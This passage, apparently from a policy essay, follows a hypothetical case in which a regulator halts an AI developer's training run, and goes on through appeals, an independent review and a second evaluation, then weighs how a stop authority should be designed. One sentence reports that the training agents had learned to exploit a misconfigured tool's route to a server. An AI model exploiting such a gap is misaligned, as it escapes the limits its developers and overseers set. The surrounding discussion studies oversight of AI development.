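4. **Day 5, the supervisor.** She orders a 14-day halt to the run and to a smaller one that uses the same tool. Harrier's products stay on sale. She publishes her reasons, tells the company to preserve its logs, and asks the supervisors at other developers to look for the same fault.
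5. **Day 9, a judge.** Harrier appeals. The judge upholds the main halt but lifts the other, because the smaller run had no connection to the internet.
6. **Day 18, the independent body.** It votes five to two to extend the halt by up to 60 days. Harrier must find the cause, close the route to the server, and pass a test by a second evaluator, whom the body chooses by lot.
7. **Day 47, the second evaluator.** He reports that the tool was indeed set up wrongly, but that the agents had also learned to use the gap. Harrier has closed it and passes the test.
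8. **Day 50, the supervisor.** She lets training resume on isolated computers and, after two quiet weeks, lifts the remaining restrictions. The state compensates Harrier for the four days it lost on the smaller run, because she could easily have checked whether that run was connected.

The head of training was partly right, so if the supervisor had needed to prove him wrong before acting, she would have let the run continue. If she had refused to act on day 5, the evaluator could have asked the independent body to review her refusal. Once she paused the run, training would have resumed on day 19 if the body had failed to vote.

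Harrier lost 45 days on its main run, which might have let a close competitor overtake it. Rosenbacke and colleagues would address this by having the stop authority take effect only once a set number of laboratories had signed up. A national law would do more, because it would put every domestic rival under the same kind of supervisor. But nobody on the list could have stopped a run by a foreign rival whose agents had the same fault.
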